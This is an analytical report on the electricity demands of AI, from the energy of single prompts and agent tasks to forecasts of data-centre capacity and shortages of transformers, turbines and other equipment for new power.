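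Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh. This is higher than Google's figure partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The two estimates also cover different services and prompts. Even at 0.6 Wh, one prompt uses very little electricity, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for less than four minutes.

Simple prompts account for little of AI's total electricity use. If a billion people each sent ten prompts a day at 0.6 Wh each, they would use 2.2 TWh a year. AI's 30 GW of capacity, running at half power on average, would use about 130 TWh a year. The IEA similarly calculates that replacing all conventional internet searches with simple AI queries would take less than 4 TWh a year. Most of AI's electricity must therefore go to heavier uses, including training, experiments, long reasoning, video and agents.

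### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent works through a task over many turns, running programs or searching files and deciding what to do next. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, as both a reasoning model and an agent. They used one server with two recent NVIDIA GPUs and measured the power use of the whole server.

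| Task | Average output tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem (MATH-500), reasoning off | 1,488 | 12 Wh |
| Same, reasoning on | 1,800 | 15 Wh |
| Harder competition problem (AIME), reasoning off | 5,991 | 50 Wh |
| Same, reasoning on | 10,506 | 87 Wh |
| Repairing a fault in real software, as an agent | about 51,000 | 830 Wh |

Reasoning barely changed the energy per token, but the model wrote more tokens, which raised the energy per problem by 21% on the easier set and 75% on the harder one. The coding agent took about 35 minutes per task, at an average power of 1,406 watts. While it waited for a program to finish, the GPUs' combined power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the CPUs stayed active.

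One coding task used 830 Wh, nearly 1,400 times Ostrovsky's figure for a chatbot prompt. Much of that gap arises because the researchers gave the server one task at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many requests together. The same server used 58 joules per output token when running the agent, 30 when solving mathematics problems one at a time, and 0.92 when handling many chats together. Handling one request at a time therefore seems to account for a factor of about 32 in the 63-fold difference between the agent and the busy chat service. The remaining factor of two comes from pauses for other programs and from rereading an ever longer history.

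If the agent's tokens had used only 0.92 joules each, the task would have taken 13 Wh. A real service would need more than 13 Wh because it has to process the long history, and the leading commercial models may use more energy per token than a 27-billion-parameter model. The 830 Wh figure is a careful measurement of one machine, but multiplying it by the number of agent tasks in the world would not reliably estimate their total energy use.

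AI services can avoid much of the computation for long inputs by reusing stored results from earlier processing. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the median agent request carried 68,000 tokens of context. A typical chat prompt in the comparison had 750 to 1,050, so the agent's context was 65 to 90 times as long. But the service had already processed and stored about 93% of that context, leaving some 5,000 tokens to compute, 5 to 7 times as many as in a chat prompt. An agent still makes many such requests in one task.

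Failed attempts also use energy. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes work by Panigrahy and Tyagi, who divided the energy used in all attempts by the number of goals achieved. On the same tasks, agents used about four times as much energy per success as a single request to the model. But they used less where calling another program replaced a long stretch of generated text. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared a direct query with set-ups of one, two and four agents on software tasks. Energy use generally rose as the set-up became more complex.

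These ratios range from four to more than a thousand because the studies compare different things. The IEA says that agent, reasoning and video tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text, while *When Is Smaller Greener?* compares two ways of doing the same job. A November 2026 review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, says the energy use of agents "remains largely unexplored". Many studies also rely only on the GPUs' own power meters, which missed 41% to 45% of the electricity used by Luo and colleagues' server, not counting the building's cooling.

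Luo and colleagues also limited the GPUs' power, which gives a small test of whether slower chips do more work per joule. With mathematics problems, lowering the limit from 400 to 300 watts per GPU divided the speed by 3.1 and multiplied the server's energy per token by 2.5, since the rest of the server drew power for longer. With chats, the same change saved 4% of the energy per token, but a separate run at the same load differed by about as much, so the saving may be random variation. An operator who wanted more computing from a fixed electricity supply would have to choose the limit for each kind of work.

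### Why cheaper tasks have not reduced the total

Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy each one uses. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If a tenfold fall had applied to everything these data centres did, they would have done 15 times as much work as the year before. The IEA also reports that the main AI companies' active users tripled that year, so each user would have accounted for about five times as much work.

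Actual growth was less regular, because these data centres also train models and no single rate applies to all tasks. But the calculation shows how both trends can hold at once. Figures like the IEA's track a fixed kind of task, while users move to longer and harder ones. Someone who replaces 20 prompts with one agent session may use far more electricity, even if both kinds of task now need only a tenth of what they once did. Developers have also used efficiency gains for larger models, as Ostrovsky notes. Estimating how much of the saving this rebound effect cancels requires economic models.

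### Data centres and the grid: 19% against 2%

In November 2026 the insurance broker Howden found that power to data centres had risen 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity had risen 2% a year (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold* (Lisay, 2026) makes the same comparison in its headline.

Data centres' 19% growth rate and the grid's 2% apply to very different amounts. Data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, according to Howden, so 19% growth adds demand equal to about 1% of the grid, or half of the grid's yearly growth. If both rates continued, data centres would need more than all of each year's new capacity once their share of the grid passed 10.5% (0.02 ÷ 0.19), in about five years.

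An average of 19% a year since 2000 is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory's estimates. Shehabi and colleagues say US data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005 and grew little from about 2010 to 2016. If use was around 30 TWh in 2000, half the later plateau, it grew by an average of 8% a year to 2024. Even if it started at 20 TWh, the average was only 10%. At 19% a year, use in 2000 would have been about 3 TWh. Unless Howden is counting something other than electricity used, its figure better describes the years since 2018.

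The 2% is weak evidence of how fast the grid could grow, because for most of the period Americans hardly needed more electricity. Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026) cites IEA figures that imply US demand grew only about 1% a year from 2016 to 2025, so utilities had little reason to build faster. They may still find it hard to speed up. Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies told Fortune that after some 25 years of slow growth, utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure".

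Howden estimates that data centres might need up to 58% of their power from outside the grid by 2030, though it considers this unlikely. The estimate assumes that their share of the grid stays at 5%, which the two growth rates don't require. In the laboratory's figures, data centres' share of US electricity has already risen from 1.9% to 4.7% in six years.

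## Forecasts and economic models: how much power AI will ask for

The latest forecasts are that data centres worldwide will use 1,000 to 1,200 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, at least double the 2025 figure, and that the largest training runs will each draw several gigawatts. Some forecasters extrapolate from the past growth of training runs, some count chips, spending or building projects, and a few model the whole economy. Several forecasts from 2024 and 2025 already look too low.

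### Extending the growth of training runs

In 2024 Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and supporting equipment, they needed 27 MW. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest run of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much. Better chips, shorter numbers and longer runs would together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, which gives

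**27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW**

Epoch AI then estimated how much power one US company could get. It assumed that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, and the best-supplied company could devote about 8 GW of that to one run. So 6 GW seemed attainable. But because the 30 GW is the difference between two much larger numbers, it changes a lot with the assumed growth rate. At 10% a year AI would get only 11 GW, and at 20% it would get 59 GW. Epoch AI's own range for a single run was 2 to 45 GW.

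EPRI published a more detailed model in 2025, prepared with Epoch AI. It estimates growth in power by dividing growth in training compute, 4.2-fold a year (with an interval of 3.6 to 4.9), by growth in the length of training runs (10% to 20% a year) and in hardware efficiency (33% to 52% a year). Random draws from these ranges gave a central estimate of 2.6-fold growth in power a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9. The power needed for the largest training run would rise from around 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

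The central estimate is higher than the historical growth of 2.2-fold a year because EPRI expects training runs to stop lengthening so quickly and companies to compensate by using more chips. EPRI concedes that companies might accept slower growth in compute instead. Its model also sets no limit on how much power the grid can deliver, and EPRI doubts that a 10 GW training run is feasible by 2030.

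These forecasts depend heavily on their exact start and end dates. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends a trend of 2.1-fold growth a year to reach about 10 GW. EPRI's low case has slightly faster growth but reaches only about 4 GW. At the same growth rate, a forecast that starts from 150 MW and runs to the end of 2030 will be about three times as high as one that starts from 100 MW and runs to the beginning of 2030.

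### What companies have built since

EPRI listed the large sites that AI companies were planning in August 2025. The table compares three of those plans with Epoch AI's estimates for November 2026.

| Site | Plan in August 2025 | Power capacity of computing equipment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | 450 MW in 2025, eventually 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW |
| xAI, second Memphis site (Colossus 2) | over 1 GW, no date | 946 MW |
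| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | 200 MW in 2025, 1.2 GW in 2026 | 824 MW |

The planned figures cover whole sites, while the November figures leave out cooling. With cooling and other overheads, Abilene's capacity is probably between 1.0 and 1.15 GW, so it is close to schedule. Only 0.3 GW was running there in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025, Microsoft paused the later phases of a 1.5 GW site for OpenAI in Wisconsin, perhaps temporarily. Anthropic predicted that the largest training runs would need 5 GW by 2027, but had published no concrete plan for a cluster of that size.

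Under Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, the largest training run would now need about 215 MW, and under EPRI's, 400 to 650 MW. All three sites exceed both forecasts. But a site can serve many users and train several models at once, so its size shows only that companies have enough power for larger runs than forecast. The power capacity of the largest single site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, near the low end of EPRI's range of growth rates.

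### From chips and spending to gigawatts

A forecast for one training run leaves out AI's other uses of power. To estimate the total, EPRI started from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and projected its growth in several ways, assuming that the United States would have half of the capacity.

| What the projection extends | Yearly growth | World AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips, allowing for better efficiency | 64% | 120 GW |
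| An ambitious expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW |
| Cloud companies' investment, growing as fast as in 2025 | 40% | 100 GW |
| Investment growing as Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts | 5% | 60 GW |

The largest cloud companies were expected to invest $371 billion in AI data centres in 2025, which would require about 10 GW of power, or one gigawatt for every $37 billion. About half the money would go on chips, enough for some five million B200s, and each B200 needs close to 2 kilowatts with its supporting equipment. EPRI assumes that the ratio of investment to power will hold because chip performance per watt and per dollar is improving at similar rates, 40% and 30% a year. But if those rates continue, a dollar would pay for about 30% less power capacity after five years.

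The 100 GW in the third row also looks too low for the assumptions behind it. EPRI describes adding 14 GW in 2025, with annual additions growing 40% a year through 2029. With the initial 10 GW, that comes to about 160 GW.

Even the starting point was uncertain. EPRI based its 10 GW figure on chip shipments up to mid-2024 and an outside estimate for the beginning of 2025. Growth of 64% a year would have brought the total to 16 GW by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI later put the actual total at about 30 GW. The same growth rate from 30 GW gives almost 220 GW by the end of 2029, nearly twice EPRI's figure for that date.

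### The latest totals

Most other forecasts cover all data centres, not just AI. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, forecasts that their electricity use will double to 1,000 TWh in 2030 and that AI will account for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. In April the IEA had forecast 950 TWh. Total data centre capacity is now 120 GW and will also double, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

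Gartner (2026) expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 447 TWh in 2025 to over 1,200 TWh in 2030, and their capacity from 104 GW to 290 GW. This implies that electricity use will grow by 22% a year, compared with 16% in the IEA's forecast. In both forecasts, data centres use a little under half their capacity on average in 2030, so differences in utilisation do not explain the gap.

Part of it may come from cooling. Gartner projects the following consumption, in TWh:

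| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
| AI servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| Total | 447 | 565 | 702 |

In Gartner's forecast, AI accounts for nearly all the growth in server consumption, and cooling and other infrastructure adds about 50% to what the servers use. But Smith and colleagues estimate that AI sites need only about 15% on top of what their computing equipment uses. At that rate, Gartner's 2027 total would be about 60 TWh lower. The comparison is rough because Gartner's "other infrastructure" may include storage and network equipment.

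The IEA also gives more weight to shortages. According to *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), from the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, the IEA bases its forecast mainly on the number of servers sold worldwide each year and uses satellite images to follow construction at 93 large AI sites. The capacity of these sites rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when they are finished. But the IEA expects shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment to last for years, so it lowered its outlook. It expects 120 GW of new capacity by 2030, over three-quarters of it for AI. With the 30 GW of AI capacity that existed at the end of 2025, total AI capacity would reach at least 120 GW, far below the 220 GW that recent growth would imply.

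EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. EPRI built these scenarios from a list of operating, unfinished and announced projects in each state. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, considers this the best view for grid planners because it shows where the demand will be. However, Mytton warns that it depends on noisy announcements and on assumptions about how many projects get finished, and calls it more a record of claims on future power than a direct forecast.

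Some published figures disagree because of conversion errors. EPRI's 2025 white paper cites Shehabi and colleagues' projection that US data centres will use 6.7% to 12% of the country's electricity in 2028. The paper gives the equivalent capacity as 45–90 GW in one column of a table and 74–132 GW in the next.

### The rebound effect

All these forecasts assume that computing will become more efficient, but efficiency also affects how much computing people want. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for steam power as it became cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price.

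Suppose electricity is the only cost of a service and efficiency doubles, so the price of the service halves. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.7, use of the service rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62. Electricity use then falls by 19%, instead of the 50% it would fall if use of the service stayed the same. With an elasticity of −1.2, use of the service rises by a factor of 2.3 and electricity use increases by 15%.

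AI is different because electricity is a small part of its cost, less than a tenth of the rental price for an H100. Doubling the chip's efficiency would cut the cost of its computing by only 3% to 4%, and at a price elasticity of −0.7, demand for computing would rise by 2% to 3%. If that were the whole effect, nearly all of the energy saving would remain.

However, efficiency also increases demand for AI in other ways. The same advances in chipmaking usually make computing cheaper to buy as well as to power. They also make new products possible, such as agents that work for hours. An elasticity estimated from existing products does not capture this new demand. Epoch AI notes that AI methods have become orders of magnitude more efficient while their power consumption has risen greatly. It doubts that further efficiency gains will reduce power consumption as long as companies have a strong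 incentive to expand.

When power is scarce, the rebound is complete, because a company that can get only 100 MW will use all of it, however efficient its chips are.

### DeepSeek as a test

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with around 10% of the training compute. Training it took about 3 MW, compared with 27 MW for Llama. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the five months between the two models would account for only a 1.6-fold reduction in compute, so this was an unusually large step. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips, and NVIDIA's shares fell 17% in one day.

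Spending rose instead. EPRI reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to invest over $320 billion in 2025, mostly in AI, up from $230 billion the year before. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to raise that by 75% in 2026. At EPRI's $37 billion per gigawatt, the 2026 budgets would pay for about 19 GW if all the money went to AI.

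The evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek's efficiency caused the increase. Microsoft announced its $80 billion budget on 3 January, before R1 appeared, and companies plan such projects well in advance. Nobody knows what they would have spent without DeepSeek. But after learning that a strong model could be trained with a tenth of the compute, they had nearly two years to cut back, and they expanded instead.

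### Adding AI to a model of the energy system

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, examined the rebound over a longer period. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which calculates the prices at which energy supply and demand balance, and ran it for the United States up to 2050. The amount of AI computing in the model depends on price and income. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5% (an income elasticity of 2.5).

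| Assumption | AI electricity use in the United States |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no gain in efficiency | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 |
| Price elasticity between −0.2 and −1.2 (baseline −0.7) | within 5% of the baseline |
| Income elasticity of 3.5 | about 150% above the baseline by mid-century |
| Efficiency rises 2.8-fold per decade | somewhat below the baseline |
| Efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 | "implausibly low" |

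Demand responds only weakly to price, which fits electricity's small share of AI's costs. Kim and colleagues conclude that measures such as an electricity tax would do little on their own to restrain demand. Income matters far more, but its effect is the least certain. Studies of comparable services suggest an income elasticity of 1.6 to 2.0, and even the baseline value is higher than that.

The results for efficiency reflect the model's assumptions more than they reflect AI. The baseline holds efficiency fixed, so computing grows exactly as fast as electricity use, doubling between 2030 and 2050, or rising 3.5% a year. AI's total computing currently grows 2.3-fold a year. GCAM ties demand to national income, so it in effect assumes that the boom is over by 2030. With computing growing that slowly, electricity use would collapse if chips improved by a third every year, as in the fastest case.

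The model's count of operations is also hard to take literally and works better as an index of AI use. Kim and colleagues doubled the energy per operation they had found in the literature to match observed electricity use. The result is about 13 billion operations per joule, whereas a site full of GB200 chips achieves around 300 billion in training. The study is most helpful for showing that a forecast for 2050 depends mainly on how long efficiency keeps improving and how fast people find new uses for AI, and hardly at all on the price of electricity.

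### A growth model with a physical ceiling

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, lets the boom feed itself. Investment buys computing, computing automates work, automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output goes into more computing. Unlike simple extrapolations, it also has hardware progress slow down as it nears a ceiling. If *H* is the current efficiency, *H*₀ the efficiency at the start and *H*max the ceiling, the normal growth rate is multiplied by

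**(log *H*max − log *H*) ÷ (log *H*max − log *H*₀)**

This factor starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. GATE applies it to computing per dollar, but the same formula can be used for operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that chips can become at most 207 times as efficient as the H100. At a steady 40% a year, they would take 16 years to get there. With the slowdown, they would be only 29 times as efficient by then. The difference is modest over the first five years, when the gain would be 4.2-fold with the slowdown and 5.4-fold without it.

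GATE also caps the world's total computing. It multiplies Ho and colleagues' limit, rounded to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, by 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth in a year, on the grounds that more waste heat could harm the environment. The cap is 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. Computing at that scale would draw about 1.6 million GW, more than 400 times the world's expected electricity use in 2030. (Ho and colleagues' limit is for 4-bit arithmetic, so a cap for 16-bit operations would be about 16 times lower.)

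A cap that high has no effect this decade. Adjustment costs, which represent shortages of factories, equipment and materials, slow growth in GATE much sooner. The cost of new computing rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, and 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. GATE has no separate limit for power plants or grid connections, so it cannot show whether electricity would run short first.

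### The forecast of 1999 and the sceptics

Forecasters have badly overestimated computing's electricity use before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could use half within a decade. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the 8% figure and found it about eight times too high. In 2018, data centres used 1.9% of the country's electricity.

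Amory Lovins, a physicist who co-founded the energy institute RMI, argues that claims like these led investors to build hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and that this is happening again. He has long held that using electricity more efficiently is cheaper than building new plants. Koomey objects more to how the forecasts are made. He argues that computing changes too quickly for forecasts more than a few years ahead to be reliable, and that people who extend a recent surge in demand tend to miss the efficiency gains that follow.

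Requests for grid connections also inflate demand forecasts. A developer who does not know which utility can deliver power soonest may apply to several. If it files the same 500 MW project with four utilities but builds it only once, their combined forecasts will overstate demand by 1.5 GW. Some applicants have neither land nor customers and hope to sell their place in the queue. The IEA notes that even serious applicants often ask for a bigger connection than they need at first. Utilities usually earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them little reason to question high forecasts.

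Many plans for data centres are unrealistic. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grids can now supply at their peak, and Asianet Newsable quotes the IEA as saying that "not all this prospective capacity will be built". In August 2026, developers in the United States had plans for about 180 GW of gas-fired generation for data centres, according to Portfolio. In April, the IEA forecast that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation might be powering data centres worldwide by 2030.

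Duplicate requests for power distort some forecasts much more than others. They can inflate a list of announced projects, such as the one behind EPRI's 2026 scenarios, unless the forecaster removes them. They barely affect the IEA's figures, because a developer who requests power in four places can install each server in only one of them.

### Growth since 2023

The failed forecasts that sceptics cite are a weaker guide now than they were a few years ago, because much of the predicted growth has happened. Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers were already using. Estimates of current use are now much closer together, with the IEA's and Gartner's figures for 2025 differing by less than 10%.

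Recent errors have mostly been underestimates. In 2024 EPRI estimated that data centres might use up to 9.1% of US electricity by 2030, and its new range starts at 9%. In a 2025 report, Epoch AI projected that AI would use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030, about 320 TWh. On Gartner's figures, AI servers and their share of the cooling will use more than that in 2027. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* notes that many forecasts have risen over the past year.

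Koomey does not dispute that data centres' electricity use is growing. He and Masanet helped show that it was fairly flat in the 2010s, but they also co-wrote Shehabi and colleagues' report, which projected that data centres could use 12% of US electricity by 2028. Their record supports a narrower warning about trusting project lists and forecasts for distant dates.

Demand could still fall short of forecasts for financial reasons. Technology companies can no longer fund data-centre investment on their own, and the IEA says the pace of construction will depend on capital markets and on the returns investors expect from AI. EPRI's estimates for 2030 range from 60 GW to 140 GW, almost entirely because of different assumptions about how much companies will spend and how many chips they can buy. If investors lost confidence, AI's demand for power could stop growing well before chips became efficient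 enough to stop it.

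## Resource estimates: land, materials, equipment and fuel for new power

The United States has enough land, metal ore and natural gas to add 100 GW of power for AI. It is short of large transformers, gas turbines and trained workers, and manufacturers have already sold most of the turbines they can deliver before 2030. Factories can expand within a few years, so these shortages should ease, but probably not before the early 2030s.

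The 100 GW figure comes from *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025), by an engineer who helped lead the development of two supercomputer lines. It is an estimate of the new power US data centres will need by 2030, equal to a 20% increase in the country's electricity generation. Used continuously, 100 GW amounts to 876 TWh a year. This is more than Smith and colleagues' central projection of 649 TWh for all US data centres in 2030, so 100 GW is a demanding test case.

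### Land for a gigawatt

A power plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. Nuclear plants in the United States average a little over 90%, and a gas plant that serves a steady load can reach about the same level. A solar farm in a sunny place reaches about 25%, so 4 GW of panels would produce as much energy in a year as a data centre with a steady 1 GW load uses.

An off-grid site needs more panels than that because it must get through short winter days and cloudy weeks. Vernon calculates in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* that a data centre, apparently of 100 MW, would need 526 MW of solar in Yuma, Arizona, or 851 MW in San Antonio, Texas, with generators supplying the last 1% of its energy. Much of the panels' summer output would be wasted, which lowers their useful capacity factor to 19% in Yuma and 12% in San Antonio.

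Two solar farms in Nevada give a realistic range for the land solar power needs, 5.0 to 7.7 acres per megawatt. According to Mojave Project's *Transforming the Desert*, one has 300 MW on 2,300 acres and the other has 275 MW on 1,387 acres. For nuclear power, the table uses the US Department of Energy's figure of a little over a square mile for a 1,000 MW plant.

| Source of a steady 1 GW | Capacity factor | Capacity needed | Land for 1 GW | Land for 100 GW |
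|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, Yuma | 19% | 5.3 GW | 107–163 km² | 10,700–16,300 km² |
| Solar and batteries, San Antonio | 12% | 8.5 GW | 174–264 km² | 17,400–26,400 km² |
| Nuclear | 92% | 1.1 GW | about 3 km² | about 300 km² |
| Gas | 90% | 1.1 GW | under 1 km² | under 100 km² |

The land figures for gas and nuclear leave out wells, pipelines and mines. The solar figures may be somewhat too high, because Vernon's design uses the panels' direct current without converting it, while owners usually rate a solar farm by the smaller output it delivers to the grid. Batteries add little to the total. The Mojave Project describes a 440 MWh battery on six acres, and at that density, enough storage to supply a gigawatt for 16 hours would take up less than 1 km².

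At Yuma's rate, 100 GW of solar would cover an area equal to 4% to 6% of Nevada. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that researchers from Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe searched the US Southwest for suitable parcels and found room for 1,200 GW of off-grid solar and storage with gas backup. If the 1,200 GW is the capacity of the solar panels rather than data centre demand, the land could still support about 140 to 230 GW of steady demand.

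A shortage of land can still rule out a site. A one-gigawatt data centre in Yuma would need a square of panels 10 to 13 kilometres on a side, which is practical in a desert but not near most cities. Training can take place far from users, so the Southwest would suit training better than services that need fast replies.

### What off-grid solar costs

The same researchers found that a system with 44% solar was economically viable for training, and that one with up to 90% might be viable for companies that want to cut emissions. According to North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, the 90% system costs $23 per megawatt-hour more than gas alone, and the 44% system costs nearly the same as gas. For a data centre that draws a steady gigawatt, the $23 premium comes to about $200 million a year. EPRI's ratio of investment to power implies that the data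 centre itself costs around $37 billion.

*Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, a 2026 preprint, implies much higher costs. It compares off-grid systems across the continental United States and finds that running everything on direct current saves 17%, or 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If 7 cents is 17% of the cost, the conventional system costs about 41 cents per kilowatt-hour and the direct-current one about 34. These averages include cloudy regions, and the solar systems appear to have no gas backup, so they need enough panels and batteries for the worst weeks of the year.

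An AI company that cannot get power any other way might accept even 34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, an H100's electricity would cost 58 cents an hour, still well below what it costs to rent the chip.

### Copper and transformer steel

Copper goes into cables, transformer windings and almost every other part of an electrical system. A commonly quoted industry figure for data centres is 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, which probably overstates the need at newer sites. Solar farms use up to about 5 tonnes per megawatt. On those figures, 100 GW of data centres would need 2.7 million tonnes, and the 530 GW of solar panels to run them in Yuma would need roughly the same amount.

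The US Geological Survey estimates that the world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year and has reserves of nearly a billion tonnes. Building the new power capacity over five years would use about 5% of each year's output and 0.5% of the reserves in total. The reserves are large enough, but a new mine often takes more than ten years to open, so a sudden increase in demand could raise prices for a long time. Gas or nuclear plants would need much less copper than solar.

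Transformer cores require grain-oriented electrical steel, which is mostly iron with about 3% silicon. The raw materials are plentiful, but few mills can make the steel. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*, so US transformer factories depend on that company and on imports.

### Large transformers

A power plant connected to the grid needs a generator step-up transformer, which raises the plant's output voltage to the level of the transmission lines. A data centre needs transformers to lower the voltage. Manufacturers build the largest units to order.

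The average wait for a step-up transformer had shortened slightly to 143 weeks by the second quarter of 2025, according to *Mind the gap* by Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy that surveys suppliers. By the first quarter of 2026 it had passed 160 weeks, about three years, according to ColoradoBiz. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy PwC who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Other equipment arrives sooner. Switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits, took an average of 44 weeks in mid-2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

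Data centres are only one cause of rising demand for transformers. Demand for step-up transformers rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, largely because each new wind or solar farm needs at least one. Solar farms need a lot of transformer capacity for the energy they supply because the transformers must handle peak output. Four gigawatts of grid-connected solar need nearly four times the transformer capacity of a gas plant that produces the same energy in a year. An off-grid site that runs on direct current avoids most of this equipment.

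For 2025, Wood Mackenzie estimated that the US supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand, according to Power Magazine, and that prices had risen 77% since 2019. Manufacturers are now expanding:

- Siemens Energy plans to raise its capacity for transformers and gas-insulated switchgear by about 50% by 2030, executives told analysts in August (Utility Dive reported the call). Its investments include €220 million for a transformer factory in Nuremberg, according to Siemens Energy.
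- Hitachi Energy is building a factory in Ontario for transformer insulation, which North America has mostly imported from Europe. T&D World's *Powering the Grid* gives a completion date of 2028.
- GE Vernova bought the transformer maker Prolec in February and expects its investments there to increase output materially in 2028.

A 30% shortfall means supply covers 70% of demand, so if every supplier expanded by 50%, as Siemens Energy plans to, supply would reach 105% of 2025 demand. The planned factories could end the shortage by about 2030 if demand stopped growing. ColoradoBiz cites a Wood Mackenzie scenario in which data centres' share of the US electrical equipment market rises to 40%, from just under 2% in 2020, so demand will probably keep growing.

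### Gas turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova (2026) announced its production targets with its results in July, and *GE Vernova Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, gives its contracts at the end of September. The Siemens Energy figures come from the August call, and the Mitsubishi figures come from a briefing that Utility Dive covered and from Reuters' *MHI To Double Gas Turbine Production Capacity By FY2030* (2026).

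| Maker | Under contract | Output | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 122 GW, including reservations | 20 GW a year | 24 GW a year in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of orders | 15–16 GW in 2026 | large turbines from about 35 units to 50 in 2027, medium ones from 80 to 100 by 2028 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of orders for large turbines | – | double the 2024 level by fiscal 2030 |

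GE Vernova's contracts equal six years of production at its current rate. They include slot reservations, which customers buy to hold a place in the production schedule before placing a firm order. In December its chief executive, Scott Strazik, forecast at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027. About 90 GW of that would be firm orders, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards*.

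MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that, at 150 GW, the company would effectively be sold out through 2032. GE Vernova's production targets support this, since it would deliver about 141 GW from 2028 to 2032 if output rises to 27 GW in 2029 and stays at 30 GW after 2030.

Siemens Energy quotes lead times of three years or more for gas turbines. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada, head of Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gives five years or more and says the company is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. But Mitsubishi Heavy's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said in August that the ten turbines ordered in the previous quarter, for Japan and the United States, were due between 2028 and 2030. The wait may depend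 on the region, and Cavada may also have meant complete plants, which take longer than the turbines alone.

Data centres accounted for about a fifth of GE Vernova's contracted gas capacity in mid-2026, but this share understates their effect because utilities also buy turbines to serve them. Cavada puts annual worldwide demand for gas-fired capacity at more than 100 GW, over three times the average in the decade before the pandemic. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, thinks annual demand could reach 120 GW, about half of it from the United States.

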